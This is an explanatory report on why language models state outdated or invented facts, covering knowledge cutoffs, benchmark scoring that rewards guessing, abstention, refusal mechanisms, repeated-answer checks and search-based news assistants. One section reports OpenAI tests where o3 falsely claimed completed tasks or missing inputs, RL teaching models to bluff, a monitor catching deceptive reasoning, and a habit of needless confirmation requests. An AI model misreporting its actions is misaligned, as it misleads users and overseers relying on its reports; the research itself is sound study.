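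A probe trained on the models' internal vectors to detect facts that had changed after the models' training scored 80 to 93 per cent. This is surprising because the models can't have read about those changes. Part of the explanation may be that some roles change hands more often than others. For facts with at least one earlier change, a simple formula based on how often the role had changed scored 71 per cent, against about 91 per cent for the probe. The researchers have not established where the rest of the signal comes from, and they tested only models with up to 9 billion weights.

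### Tests with dated questions

A model's statements about what it knows are unreliable, and can either understate or overstate its knowledge. Qian and colleagues offered models several possible values for each economic fact, each paired with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". GPT-5 picked the right value for 76 per cent of the facts, where chance was about 27 per cent, but chose "I know this value" only 38 per cent of the time. It was right about 61 per cent of the facts it marked as unknown. Llama 3.3 overstated its knowledge, choosing "I know this value" for facts dated up to early 2023, long past the point where its accuracy had fallen to chance.

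Changing the date in the prompt altered GPT-5's reports of what it knew without removing the knowledge. When Qian and colleagues told it to answer as if on a date before each event, the share of answers it marked as already known fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but its accuracy hardly changed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model denied knowing about anything from November 2023 onwards but, after a hint about its cutoff, gave details of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November.

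A model also has nothing to check a false report against when the event is missing from its training text. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models questions about world events along with a news-style passage containing a false answer. The instructions let the models use their own knowledge and told them to give the answer they believed if that knowledge and the passage conflicted.

| Model | False answer adopted, events before the cutoff | False answer adopted, events after the cutoff |
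|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% |

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 87 per cent of the questions about later events when it was given a true passage. So its accuracy on recent events depended mostly on whether the supplied text was true, which matters for any assistant that relies on search.

Benchmarks of this kind also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that between 24 and 64 per cent of the time-sensitive questions in the benchmarks it examined had outdated answer keys by July 2025. A model that gives the current answer to such a question loses a mark, so low scores on an old test can result from outdated answer keys rather than from the model's errors.

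### Why further training is a poor cure

Developers could not keep a model up to date with everything that changes, either by continuing to train it on new facts or by editing its weights directly. Cheng and colleagues note that somebody edits Wikipedia about every two seconds, and most shops, families and clinics never appear there. Editing the weights also requires someone to first find out which of the model's facts are wrong.

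A change to the weights may not spread to related answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained copies of a small OLMo 2 model on examples with every year shifted by a fixed amount. When asked for the current year, the copies gave the shifted year almost exactly, even when it was 2223, but only one of the eight copies used verb tenses that matched the new year. Editing the weights directly moved the tenses to within six years of the target in all eight cases, yet the edited models still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023. Similarly, a model could learn the name of a pharmacy's new owner and still direct complaints to the old one.

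New training can also damage what a model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Pęzik and colleagues cite it as one reason developers rarely make major updates to a released model.

Training on new facts could also increase hallucination. Each example rewards the model for answering a question whose answer its weights did not contain, so the model may learn to answer such questions even when the new examples don't cover them. Pęzik and colleagues report results consistent with this from two versions of Mistral Small, an open model: the original and one that had gone through further pretraining. On questions about events in 2025, the original attempted only 15 answers, all wrong, and declined the rest. On 252 questions about events after its cutoff, the further-trained version got 20 fully right and 27 partly right, so it must have attempted at least 47. Pęzik and colleagues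 attribute its fully correct answers to guessing or grading errors, and the original's refusals to stronger training to decline. A further-trained model can therefore attempt more answers about recent events without having much more information about them. But the two versions were also trained differently in how to respond, so the comparison can't show that new facts caused the change.

### The user's own day

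A model cannot learn from further training whether a customer took a tablet this morning. If the customer says "I took it at eight", the assistant can repeat this later in the conversation, and the statement is as reliable as the customer's memory. If nobody has told the assistant, the most useful reply is to say that it doesn't know and suggest checking the packet.

Models often fail to recognise when they should abstain. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the GPT-5 models, includes results from AbstentionBench, a set of questions that lack necessary information, rest on a false assumption or have no answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 recognised 44 per cent of the cases in which it should have abstained, and its successor, gpt-5-thinking, recognised 53 per cent. The benchmark covers much more than users' private lives, but many of its questions, like one about this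 morning's tablet, don't include the information needed to answer them.

### Inputs that never arrived and actions never taken

Models have also produced false statements about their own inputs and actions. OpenAI reports that o3's replies sometimes included false claims of completed tasks or made-up past experiences. To measure this, the company removed all the images from a test that asks questions about charts. It also gave models broken browsing tools and coding tasks they could not finish, for example because they had no network access. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. A response can meet this definition without any intent to mislead.

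| Situation | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The image was missing | 87% | 9% |
| The browsing tool was broken | 61% | 11% |
| The coding task had an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI says that reinforcement learning can teach a model to bluff, because a grader that makes mistakes will sometimes reward an answer that only looks successful. To counter this, the company trained gpt-5-thinking on partly or wholly impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them.

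This remedy is better suited to the missing image than to the pharmacy's hours. When an upload fails, the model's input contains a question about a chart but no chart. A broken tool often returns an error code. Training can teach a model to respond to these signs in its input. But nothing in the question "When does the pharmacy close?" shows that the hours changed last month.

The problem also occurred in ordinary use. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over the reasoning that models produced in conversations representative of real traffic. The monitor flagged about 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's. In a separate check, 81 per cent of its flags were correct and it caught 84 per cent of the deceptive cases. Some of the flagged responses had minor faults, such as leaving out sources that the instructions required, rather than false reports of completed actions.

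OpenAI repeated its tests for such behaviour on a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and added tests for two habits it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmation, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. The low rates for gpt-5-thinking therefore apply only to that model in the situations tested, and each new model needs its own tests.

An assistant with no tool for sending prescription requests can still write "I have sent your request", and the customer may not discover the mistake until their tablets run out. A care robot that confirms a reminder it cannot set creates the same risk for someone who may be less able to notice the mistake.

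## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

An assistant that lacks the pharmacy's hours could reply that it doesn't know them. The pretraining bound explains why a pretrained model makes up answers, but post-training could teach the model to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training has not done this reliably because most tests of language models reward guessing.

### When a guess is worth making

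Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of $q$, while an abstention scores 0, so guessing scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A random guess earns an average of 0.25 points on a multiple-choice question with four options, and 1/365 of a point on a question about a stranger's birthday.

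Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $L$ points. The expected score of an answer becomes

$$q-L(1-q)$$

which is above zero only when $q>L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the examiner sets $t=L/(1+L)$ and solves for the penalty:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t=0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with exactly a 75 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 on average, the same as an abstention. With a 60 per cent chance it scores −0.6, so declining is better. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

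If 80 per cent of comparable shops close at 6, whether an assistant should guess "6" for the pharmacy depends on the penalty.

| Confidence needed, $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of guessing "6" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

Examiners can get the same effect by giving $t$ points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. Several exams for people, including India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers and told candidates the rule in advance.

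### How leaderboards reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. Under the scoring instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer can score higher than "I don't know".

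Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, without search, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The results show how much this kind of scoring can hide.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Declined | 2.6% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three in four questions wrong. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini got 20.2 per cent. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the first test because it declined to answer some questions.

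Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests will not fix the problem while the best-known tests penalize models for saying they do not know. Developers use scores on those tests to choose data, training methods and finished models, so a change that reduces false answers can appear to make a model worse.

In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions, penalizing refusals as much as wrong answers. They compared their method with KnowRL, which encourages a model to abstain at the limits of its knowledge. Longer KnowRL training made one small model refuse more often, but those refusals earned no credit, and KnowRL had the lowest average accuracy of the methods compared on that model. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that KnowRL had a different goal, but a reader who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it had made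 the model worse.

Leaderboards can't fully explain why models guess. Benchmark scores affect a model's weights only if someone trains on the benchmark or uses it to select models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar distinction and predicts that scoring reform will change training only where a benchmark is also used as training data. Developers can also reward abstention in their own training, however public tests are scored. OpenAI, where three of the 2025 preprint's four authors worked, released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy.

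### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, and they call this an open rubric. A model could then guess when there is no penalty for errors and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They also want established benchmarks to adopt such rules, because few people look at specialised hallucination tests.

On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated confidence threshold for answering rose. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, telling GPT-5 the scoring rule raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

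*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. At the highest penalty, answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than about 99 per cent likely to be right. The paper calls the models "penalty-blind" because they hardly ever abstained. Seldom abstaining may be reasonable on easy arithmetic, since a strong model is nearly always right, but it is harder to defend on the medical and science questions.

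Kalai and colleagues themselves raise the more practical objection that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Someone asking about two medicines doesn't add that a mistake would be nine times as bad as no answer. An assistant has to judge the stakes from the question, and a model that follows a stated rule well might still judge them badly.

Benchmarking practice has changed somewhat since 2025. Version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of models, dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. It added AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers (*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*). The current version gives 10 per cent of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucination (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*),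 up from 8 and 4 per cent in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model can now climb this ranking by guessing less, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. But abstention still has only a small direct effect on the ranking.

### A signal for familiar names

To decline only the questions it can't answer, a model needs something inside it that distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 research in which models' internal states, and their answers to questions about their own confidence, helped predict whether their factual answers were right.

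Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They gave the models names of real and made-up athletes, films, cities and songs, and found some directions in the models' internal vectors that were active for familiar names and others for unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" direction made the chat model decline questions about things it knew, while strengthening the "familiar" direction made it answer questions about things that didn't exist.

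These directions were found using the pretrained model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training had apparently connected refusal to a distinction the model had already learned.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, each of which responds to something recognisable, and traced how features strengthen or suppress one another. Features that lead to "I can't answer" were active by default when a user asked a question. Features for well-known people and things suppressed them:

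1. A question arrives, and the default refusal features become active.
2. If the name in the question is familiar, "known entity" features suppress the refusal.
3. Other parts of the model supply an answer, such as "basketball" for the sport that Michael Jordan plays.
4. If the name is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses the refusal, and the model declines.

The model declined to name a sport for "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, its answer was chess.

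The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. According to Anthropic, his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall any of his papers. Similarly, if a user asks for the hours of a well-known pharmacy chain's Mill Street branch, the chain's name might suppress the refusal even though the model never learned those hours.

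This account may also help explain why models described the made-up terms in *PHANTOMBENCH*, since names built from parts of real ones could seem familiar. But the evidence for the mechanism is limited to one older model and a few prompts, and the researchers say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Comparing repeated answers

People outside the company that built a model usually can't inspect its internal states, but they can ask it the same question several times. When the model has no stable answer, its responses tend to differ. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this kind of hallucination "confabulation". DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

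Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. Their method samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "until 6" and "it closes at 6 pm" count as one. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy in its simplest form is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Ten answers that all mean "6" give an entropy of 0. Three different birthdays in three attempts give $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A developer can set the system to decline to answer whenever the entropy is too high.

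Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler check on SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer. Otherwise it abstained. The wrong-answer figures in the table are the accuracies minus the researchers' scores with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
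|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

With the check, GPT-5 gave 7 percentage points fewer right answers and 30 points fewer wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro lost the most right answers for each wrong one avoided, but even for that model the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. However, the check lowers every model's accuracy, so a team working towards an accuracy target would reject it. It also requires the model to generate two answers and compare them for each reply.

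Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes an error only if its answers vary. If a model learned the pharmacy's old hours from several pages, it may answer "6" ten times out of ten. The entropy of its answers is then zero, even though the answer is wrong. Elbadry and colleagues similarly found that confidence barely helps to identify facts that have changed since training.

### How AA-Omniscience measures guessing

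*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a model knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then removed ambiguous or easy ones. Each question has one short answer, such as a name or a date.

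Models get no search tool or documents. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but don't state a numerical penalty. Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that admits ignorance but suggests some possibilities counts as not attempted, so models aren't penalised for clearly labelled guesses.

Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of replies in those four groups. The three main measures are

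$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score}=100\times\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, uses a penalty of 1, so a guess raises the expected score when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. The hallucination rate leaves out questions the model answered correctly, so a rate of 60 per cent doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the model's answers are false.

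At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall. The published figures include approximate shares of wrong answers for four models.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
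| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |

The rate for Claude 4.1 Opus and the net scores for the other three models can be calculated from the remaining figures. Claude 4.5 Haiku's results show why no single measure is enough. Its hallucination rate was low because it often declined to answer, but more than half of the answers it did give were wrong, almost the same proportion as for GPT-5.

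The launch results also showed a weakness in the net score. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Even the most cautious real model attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

Larger models were more accurate, but their hallucination rates weren't consistently lower. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in both accuracy and net score, with a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy listed by Artificial Analysis, at 57 per cent, and a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 per cent.

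### Results in late 2026

Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and drops earlier questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79 per cent accuracy and a net score of 67. These two figures are enough to estimate how often it guesses. Out of 100 questions:

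- It gets 79 right.
- The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so it gets 79 − 67 = 12 wrong.
- The other 9 are refusals or partly correct answers.
- The hallucination rate is 12 out of the 21 it didn't get right, or about 57 per cent.

Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51 and 63 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranks second for accuracy, has a rate of 59 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The two most accurate models therefore give a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on more than half of the questions they don't get right.

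Google's Gemini 4 models are far more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have rates of about 4 per cent. At its launch in October, Carbon at high effort ranked first on AA-Omniscience within the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

Carbon's accuracy has to be worked out from other figures. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes its hallucination rate as the lowest among models that answer at least 45 per cent of questions correctly, so its accuracy is at least 45 per cent. Its net score can't exceed 64, the third-highest score on Artificial Analysis' list. Since Carbon gives so few wrong answers, this limits its accuracy to about 66 per cent. The table shows both limits.

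| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if accuracy is 45% | 45 | 2.3 | 52.7 | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if accuracy is 66% | 66 | 1.4 | 32.6 | 2% |

Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 scores higher. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a 90 per cent confidence threshold, Fable 5.2 would score −29 and Carbon between 24 and 53 on the same answers. Someone looking for ideas to check later might prefer Fable 5.2, while Carbon would suit a service whose users act on the answers directly. Fable 5.2 might decline to answer more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty.

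The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one of the questions it now declines. It would have 80 right and 12 wrong, so the rate would rise from 57 to 60 per cent, although the model gave no more wrong answers than before. The combined contribution of accuracy and hallucination to the Intelligence Index would fall from 10.04 to 10.00 points. Neither the share of all questions answered wrongly nor the net score has this problem.

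The benchmark's questions are hard, in English, and mostly about professional subjects, so these percentages don't predict how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. The questions also have published answers, whereas a model may have no stored answer to a question about a single shop's hours or a customer's morning tablet. In those cases, whether the model guesses or declines to answer matters more than how many facts it has stored.

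### What abstention costs

Every confidence threshold also blocks some right answers. Suppose an assistant with perfectly calibrated confidence receives 100 questions. It is 95 per cent confident in its answers to 40 of them, 80 per cent confident in 30, and 50 per cent confident in the other 30.

| Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 23 | 0 |
| 75% | 62 | 8 | 30 |
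| 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 |

Raising the threshold from zero to 75 per cent loses 15 right answers and avoids 15 wrong ones. Raising it to 90 per cent loses another 24 right answers and avoids only 6 more wrong ones. The second increase may be sensible for questions about drug doses, but it would make the assistant tiresome for film recommendations.

GPT-5-mini lost much less by abstaining on SimpleQA. When free to decline, it gave about 6 percentage points fewer right answers than when told to guess, but 56 points fewer wrong ones. Nearly all the answers it withheld would have been wrong. SimpleQA is very hard for a small model, so the tradeoff would be less favourable on questions the model usually gets right.

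Developers can adjust this balance in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But if the reward is too high, a model can score well by declining questions it could have answered.

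Telling a model when to abstain can also make it decline questions it could answer. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such instructions stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering any question they should have declined, but both models also declined 10 per cent of the questions they had enough information to answer. The test was small and the models are old, but the same trade-off appears in the SimpleQA results. Guo and Li's theorem suggests that the trade-off won't disappear entirely, because a model with limited memory gives some false statements exactly the same confidence as true ones.

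A reply can also fall between a confident answer and a refusal. An assistant could tell the customer that many pharmacies close at 6, say that it has no current hours for this one, and suggest phoning first. This helps the customer without presenting a guess as a fact. Post-training can make such replies less likely. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that training on human preferences can make a model's language more overconfident.

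Abstaining has the least downside when the assistant can look up the answer instead. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate may be well suited to working with tools, because they can abstain on questions they can't answer. An assistant that recognises it doesn't know the pharmacy's hours can search for the current listing, whereas one that immediately answers "6" never runs the search.

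## What retrieval, tools and sensors repair

An assistant that can't state the pharmacy's hours from its weights can look them up. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software finds documents at the time of the question and places them in the model's input. If $d_1,\dots,d_k$ are the passages it finds, the probability of a reply becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x, d_1,\dots,d_k;\theta)$$

The weights $\theta$ stay the same, but the reply can now change when the shop updates its listing, so the reply has factual grounding in the strict sense.

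### How much searching helps

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on same-day news. For 14 days in February 2026, they had a model write multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News articles in six languages, and they put all 2,100 questions to each chatbot. Gemini 3 Flash got 96 per cent right, GPT-5 got 85 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, got 69 per cent.

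When the researchers turned off search, the models' accuracy on the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service fell from 89–97 per cent to 51–61 per cent. Accuracy fell most for Grok 4, which went from fewer than one mistake in each day's 25 questions to about 12. It fell least for GPT-5, by 31 percentage points.

The scores without search look high for events that happened after training, but each question had five options, so random guessing earns 20 per cent. Suppose a model could work out a share $k$ of the answers and guessed at the rest. For a typical score of 57 per cent,

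$$k+\frac{1-k}{5}=0.57$$

which gives a $k$ of about 0.46. The models could work out some answers because many questions concerned new developments in familiar stories.

The answer options also raised the scores of models with search. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test without the options on one day in April, average accuracy fell from 87 to about 71 per cent. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but they can't have learned today's news from training either.

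### Six steps that can fail

A typical search-based reply takes six steps:

1. The system decides whether to search.
2. It writes a query.
3. A search engine ranks the pages.
4. Software places passages from the top pages in the model's input.
5. The model generates a reply.
6. The reply cites its sources.

Small failure rates compound over these steps. If each of the first five steps independently works 95 per cent of the time, all five work only 77 per cent of the time.

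Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause. The last column below converts their counts into shares of all 12,600 answers.

| What went wrong | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Found a related page with different details | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Had the right information but gave an unusable answer | 9.2% | 1.1% |
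| Overrode the evidence it had found | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Misread the page, or confused names, dates or qualifications | 11.1% | 1.3% |

The three models assigned the same cause to only 54.5 per cent of the errors, so the categories are approximate. But more than 70 per cent of the errors came from failing to find the right page, and a model that had found it usually gave the right answer.

### Deciding to search and writing the query

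An assistant might not search when the answer seems like common knowledge. In an example from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, Gemini was asked in late May 2025 who the pope was and named Francis, who had died in April. It cited no page, so the answer probably came from its weights. Suzgun and colleagues' classification does not show how common this failure is, because it groups cases where the assistant did not search with cases where the search found nothing useful.

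Web search may also make assistants less likely to decline to answer. The EBU cites figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, showing that chatbots declined 31 per cent of news questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard links the change to web search. A search nearly always returns something, so the model has material for a response even when none of the pages answers the question.

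A search query can also repeat a mistake in the user's question. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real events. One article, for example, reported the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had begun or completed 53 per cent of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation. To answer correctly, a chatbot had to reject the false detail or recover the facts despite it.

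| Model | Noticed the false detail | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same four models scored between 88 and 96 per cent on unaltered questions from those days. When a question contained a false detail, they often accepted it and looked for information that fitted it. Claude often noticed the problem but still chose a wrong answer. The test had only 100 questions per model, all in English and all written to mislead, so it shows a weakness but doesn't measure how often ordinary users run into it.

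### Finding the right page

Search engines commonly compare a question with a page in one of two ways. Word-matching methods such as BM25 favour pages that share unusual words with the question. Dense retrieval turns the question $q$ and each passage $p$ into vectors and scores how close they are:

$$f(q,p)=\text{sim}\big(\text{Enc}_Q(q),\,\text{Enc}_P(p)\big)$$

Dense retrieval can match "When does it shut?" with "closing time", but it struggles with rare names, for much the same reason that language models do. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the top ten Wikipedia passages contained the answer to a PopQA question. NV-Embed is a strong dense retriever, and RPDR is their own, trained further on questions about rare subjects.

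| Retriever | Rare subjects | Frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 81.3% |

With NV-Embed, the model would lack the answer to nearly half of the questions about rare subjects, however well it read the passages. Better retrieval improved the answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the rare questions was 11.7 percentage points higher with RPDR than with Contriever, the retriever RPDR is based on. RPDR helped most with simple names that are easy to confuse, such as Pope John X and Pope John XIX. Retrieval therefore reduces the disadvantage of rare facts but does not remove it, because pages about rare subjects are also harder to find.

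Retrieving a related page can be more misleading than retrieving none. In one of Suzgun and colleagues' examples, a BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7 per cent, while English-language pages gave 10 to 12 per cent. The chatbots answered from the English pages. Their answer might be defensible as general knowledge, but it doesn't answer a question about what was reported that day.

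All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 per cent against 89 to 91 per cent for the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish scores were close to the English ones, so asking in a language other than English does not by itself explain the gap. BBC Hindi carries more local news, which is harder to find in any language, and the researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. Someone asking in Hindi about a local pharmacy could get worse answers both because of the language and because local information is harder to find.

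### Using the passage

A passage can lose its date or context before it reaches the model. Asked about bird flu for the EBU study, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, found that assistants often combined articles from different times into one account of a developing story. Putting a publication date beside each passage would help, although Suzgun and colleagues found cases where models confused an article's date with the date of the event it described.

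A model can give a wrong answer even when the right passage is in its input. Copilot's reply about the pope cited Wikipedia and gave the date of Francis's death, but still named him as the current pope. In Suzgun and colleagues' tests, 21 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's errors came from overriding the evidence, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the other models.

Some of these overrides may be improvements. A BBC article gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, and a model that chose the more precise standard figure of 4,096 kilometres was marked wrong. Training a model to follow its passages more closely would prevent some errors and cause others. In the *FutureBench* tests, GPT-5.1 already accepted most of the false passages about recent events.

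### Whether the citation supports the sentence

A citation is useful only if the cited page supports the sentence. The EBU study describes a detailed ChatGPT answer about China's exports that cited two pages, but many of its figures appeared in neither. Several assistants also linked to pages that did not exist, including some that appeared to be on the broadcasters' own sites. Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but don't support the text.

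Counting links doesn't reveal this problem. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 98 per cent of its replies to Suzgun and colleagues but ranked fifth of six models for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 85 per cent and ranked third. Across the six models, citation rate and accuracy were weakly correlated (0.31), which could easily be chance. Suzgun and colleagues also cite research in which 30 to 50 per cent of individual medical statements lacked adequate support from their sources.

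Readers could catch these errors by opening the links, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

### Tests of assistants on the news

The EBU and BBC study is among the largest tests of how assistants handle news. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions from audiences. They worked in 14 languages and rated 2,709 replies on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added a point of view to the broadcaster's reporting.

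They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the replies. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by inaccuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. The 45 per cent figure includes true replies with no usable source, so it is not a rate of false answers.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
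| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 per cent of replies. Gemini's poor overall result came from its sourcing. It gave no direct link in 42 per cent of its replies, and in 54 per cent it made a wrong or uncheckable claim about its sources, such as attributing a list of causes to CBC News while linking only to other sites. The test may have encouraged such claims, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. The raters worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were asked to use, so they had expertise but also an interest in the result.

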